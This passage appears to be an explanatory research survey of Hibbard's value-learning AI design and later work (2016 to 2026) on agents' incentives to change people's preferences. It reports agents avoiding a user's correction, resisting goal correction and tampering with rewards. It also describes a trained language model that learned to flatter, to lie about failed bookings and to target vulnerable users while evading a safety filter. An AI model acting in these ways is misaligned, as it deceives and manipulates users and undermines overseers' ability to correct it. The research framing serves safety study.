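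An action that makes people harder to please always passes because $\delta$ is negative, even if the action leaves them angry or dissatisfied with everything they have. The AI gains nothing directly from doing this, but the conditions don't discourage it either. Because $\delta$ comes from an average, the AI could also make some people easier to please and others harder. If ten people in a hundred raise their ratings by 0.5 and the other ninety lower theirs by 0.06, the average falls slightly and the action passes.

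New kinds of manipulation are even harder to detect. Both terms of $\delta$ use the environment model from just before the action, so a difference between them can't come from an improved model. But if the action changes people in a way the old model doesn't cover, the simulated people may not show the change. The agent also has to predict from past scores whether a new action will fail. In Hibbard's plan, designers force upgrades and damage on the agent during a training stage so that it learns their effects. To teach it about value manipulation in the same way, they would have to let it manipulate people.

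Even a correct prediction may not stop the agent, because failing the condition sets an action's score to 0 but doesn't rule the action out. Suppose an honest action has a predicted score of 6, and another action would score 9 but has a 30% chance of failing the condition. The second action has an expected score of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so the agent chooses it.

### How far the proof applies to the revised agent

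Hibbard wanted to show that the agent would keep this arrangement as it grew more capable. He wrote a simplified utility function with the conditions built in. This version is very strict, because utility is 0 whenever any past action fails the conditions, however well the agent behaves now. By Proposition 8.1, an ideal agent with this function would never choose to change it. The proof also implies that the agent would keep any mistake in the function.

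The self-modeling agent is not an ideal agent. Hibbard lists four ways in which it violates the assumptions of the proof, with something to be said in mitigation of each:

- It has limited resources, so it can only approximate the action with the highest expected utility. Designers could delay its start until they estimate that its errors are small enough.
- It judges actions with a learned model and not by looking ahead through its own future decisions. Hibbard takes encouragement from DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which learned to predict game scores well.
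- The environment can alter it by means other than its observations, for instance by damaging its hardware. Hibbard sees no remedy except to spend heavily on defence.
- It sometimes acts at random so that rivals can't predict it. It does so only when it calculates that a random choice has the highest expected value.

Hibbard therefore argues only that the real agent is less likely to tamper with value updating, because updating is now part of what it has learned to value. He does not prove that the agent would keep its design.

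This helps, but Dai's problem may remain. The score of an action that would permanently stop the updating depends on the people who exist just before it, and they may prefer an AI that keeps serving their current values. None of the three conditions would count against the action, because it doesn't make anyone easier to please. Hibbard would exclude direct changes to the agent's program from its list of possible actions. But he concedes that the agent could build another agent to make the changes, and that no simple filter could exclude every indirect method.

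## Later work on the incentive to change people's values, 2016 to 2026

Hibbard's proof that an ideal agent keeps its utility function assumes that the agent replaces itself only for a strict improvement. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked which agents would change their own goals if they could. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface. By sending the right command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compared three kinds of agent:

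- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It sends the command, because it will then score 1 for ever, however badly it plays.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a new function would change how it plays. The command makes no difference to its calculations, so it may send it by accident.
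- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees the change in its play. It leaves the function alone, because a program that no longer cares about winning would win less often.

The realistic agent's equations are equivalent to those in Hibbard's proof. Hibbard had shown that one of such an agent's best plans is to leave itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues proved that all of its best plans essentially leave it unchanged, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. They also point out that Hibbard's weaker result holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't rule out accidental damage.

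The same distinction applies when the utility function depends on people. Hibbard's first version of the 2012 agent, in which future people rate their own lives, is hedonistic. It changes people for the same reason that the chess program changes its code. The theorems therefore support his decision to use present values, but they also confirm that this decision has drawbacks. A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct its goals, and if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns about people, it has an incentive to stop learning.

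### Would Hibbard's agent stop its own updates?

Hibbard argued that an agent planning with today's values would have a reason to prevent value updating. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give grounds for thinking that his 2012 agent would not. They study agents that score the future by the reward function they have when they choose. At step $k$, such an agent maximises

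$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_k$ is the reward function in force at step $k$. This is the decision-time rule with a reward function in place of people's values. The paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code, not to Hibbard.

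Agents of this type can still differ in what they expect their future selves to do. In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees the correction walks around the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will stay fixed has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected on its way and collects diamonds.

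Hibbard's 2012 agent plans in the second way. For every future step, its equations pick the action that is best by its current values. In the earlier example, today's people rate world A at 0.8 and world B at 0.3, but the next generation will prefer B. An agent that foresees the updates to its values gains 0.5 by stopping them, because it then builds A instead of B. The 2012 agent, as Hibbard wrote it, expects to build A in either case, so it has no incentive to stop the updates. His worry does apply to the agent in his proof, which foresees changes to itself.

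The 2012 agent has no reason to protect the updating of its values either, and might, for some small benefit, dismantle the computers that do it. It would also waste effort, since it might spend years preparing to build A, then acquire new values and tear everything down.

Hibbard's later self-modeling agent may have more reason to stop the updates. Everitt and colleagues note that a learning method may account for future changes in the agent's values if it learns from what the agent does next, as some variants of SARSA do. Methods that assume the best possible actions will follow, such as Q-learning, may ignore those changes. The self-modeling agent learns from what followed each action in its record, including what it did after its values changed. Suppose an action once interrupted the updating for a while. The AI then kept serving the people whose values are used to score that action,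 so the action gets a high score and the agent may learn to repeat it.

The paper briefly discusses Hibbard's work, describing a "creative way" of dealing with the delusion box but objecting that he showed it to work only in specific cases. It also raises a problem for any agent that relearns its model of the world. One model might represent "90% likely to be state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would favour the opposite behaviour after the change. In Hibbard's design the ratings come from simulated people, so the AI would have to find those people again in every new model.

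The result about fixed planning assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does, and that rewards do not depend on what the reward function later becomes. The first assumption is reasonable for the AI's record of people's values, which is stored in a computer. Neither is reasonable for the values themselves, because people act on what they want and care about what they will want later. So the agent may have reasons to change people's values even if it has no reason to tamper with its record of them.

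### Whose values should count when they change?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) against using AI to engineer people's preferences. He proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which are initially uncertain what those preferences are. He also suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. In a reply that year, Hibbard saw a close match with his own 2012 paper, which he said had been "largely forgotten".

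Hibbard agreed "wholeheartedly" with the warning. But whether his own agent would heed it depends on how present people would rate futures in which their values have changed, and he left that question open. He was equally unsure how they would rate futures in which people rely on AI so much that they become feeble.

Russell later worked on this problem with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another and earn rewards. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects the person's ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person:

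$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person to $\theta_{t+1}$ after the AI takes action $a_t$. The reward $R_\theta$ for the same event can differ from one cognitive state to another, so the designers have to decide whose rating counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
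|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
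| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Designers must know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, none of which may do worse than without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

Hibbard's first version corresponds to real-time reward, and the decision-time rule without value updating corresponds to initial reward. With updating, the rule matches none of the eight exactly, because the agent uses initial reward but resets the starting point to the person's present state at every step. If the agent looked only one step ahead, this would be the same as myopic reward.

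In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and rates steps with them at 100 and steps without them at −100. Over ten steps, real-time reward gives the AI −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 for showing them every time and 100 for leaving Bob alone, so the AI converts him. By Bob's initial ratings, showing them every time is worth −1,000, so under the decision-time rule the AI leaves him alone.

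This supports Hibbard's substitution, as does a more general theorem in the paper. The theorem covers a simple class of models in which the AI can permanently change a person. If the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run, real-time reward favours making the change whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

The decision-time rule does worse if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI arrives. The AI then shows him conspiracy theories at every step, because each time it relearns his values, he still wants them. Updating helps only if he changes his mind by chance. An AI that updates then leaves him alone, whereas one that doesn't converts him back.

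A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to respect Bob's original values but Diana's later ones. No formula that uses only the ratings can do both, and that includes Hibbard's original rule and his three conditions on actions.

An AI that optimizes initial reward can also change people as a side effect. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. The AI serves his initial values by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he comes to hate it and rates every step at −10.

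Hibbard's rule removes the direct reward for making people easier to please, but it can also give the AI a reason to keep their values from changing. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player at first cares only about the score and about delivering plates of soup, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot that judges outcomes by the player's initial tastes would block the player from putting an onion in a pot, because a player who came to like handling onions would deliver fewer plates, which is worse by those initial tastes. Updating the robot as the player's tastes change would not remove this motive, because the robot would still use the player's present tastes each time it plans.

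Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they can show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows exactly how every version of a person would rate every event. Hibbard relied on an accurate model of people, but in these examples even a perfect model doesn't determine which version's ratings the AI should use.

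### Ignoring the effects of changed values

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a remedy that goes further than changing the judge. They treat people's preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then draw a diagram of how the AI's actions cause its reward, and remove every path that runs through the delicate part. The AI scores an action $a$ as

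$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the preferences people would have had if the AI had taken some default action $\bar a$. The AI calculates the rest of the future as if people had those preferences, whatever the action would really do to them.

They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would still be standing there after a push, so pushing adds nothing to its expected reward and it takes the long route. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent uses the short route. In the same way, it could respond to changes in people's values without having a reason to cause them.

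This would prevent some manipulation that Hibbard's rule allows. In the earlier example, the decision-time rule lets the AI end political quarrels by changing the opinions of ten people in a hundred, because the other ninety approve. A path-specific agent calculates as if the ten still held their opinions and the quarrels continued, so it gains nothing by changing those opinions. But it would also gain nothing by helping a smoker stop wanting cigarettes, since it ignores the effects of that change.

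The designers have to choose the default. They can freeze people's preferences at their present state, which is closest to Hibbard's proposal, assume a rule for how preferences develop, or predict how they would develop if the AI followed some harmless policy. The last option avoids a fault in Hibbard's three conditions, under which changes that would have happened anyway count against the AI. But nobody can observe what people would have become without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify the AI's effects on preferences without further assumptions.

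They tested all three options on simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every option slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the AI's reason to change people is therefore not enough if the AI still changes them while doing its job.

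*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift over time, both measured against a baseline policy. Unlike Hibbard's conditions, these limits would also cover an AI that made people harder to please. They could restrict education too, unless designers set them generously.

### Experiments with language models and people

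No published system appears to use Hibbard's rule. In 2019 he described his own agent as "not practically computable". The nearest equivalent is the version of the recommendation experiment that scored systems by users' initial preferences, but it didn't simulate people touring the future or update values.

There is better evidence for the problem he wanted to solve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards the replies with the best feedback and away from those with the worst. They used four settings:

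| Setting | What the model learned to do | Type of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent | Flattery |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views | Flattery |
| Booking | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk users out of booking | Deception and steering |
| Advice | Leave out the dangers of something harmful, so that undecided users would try it | Steering a choice |

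Before training, the model was safe in almost all of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded the behaviour. It learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

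Attempts to prevent it had limited success. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them.

These results support Hibbard's basic claim that a system trained to please people may learn to manipulate them. But none of the four settings included a measure of lasting change in what anyone wants. The users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training with up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

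Hibbard's rule might help with the lies about bookings, because a simulated person who visited the future would find that there was no ticket. It offers less protection from flattery, because the users in the therapy setting already wanted to do harmful things, and some might approve of a future in which they had done them.

Experiments with real people come closer to measuring changes in what they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief.

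Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once. The researchers measured how much people liked the conversations separately from how much they wanted to continue them.

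The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Attachment grew over the same month. People became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warm versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

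This trial is the strongest evidence here that an AI can change what people want. It doesn't show an AI learning to do so for reward, because the researchers set the model's warmth. It also suggests a gap in Hibbard's three conditions, which are meant to detect when people have become easier to please. Participants came to want the warm AI more but enjoy it less. If their ratings followed their enjoyment, the AI could pass all three conditions while making people more dependent on it.
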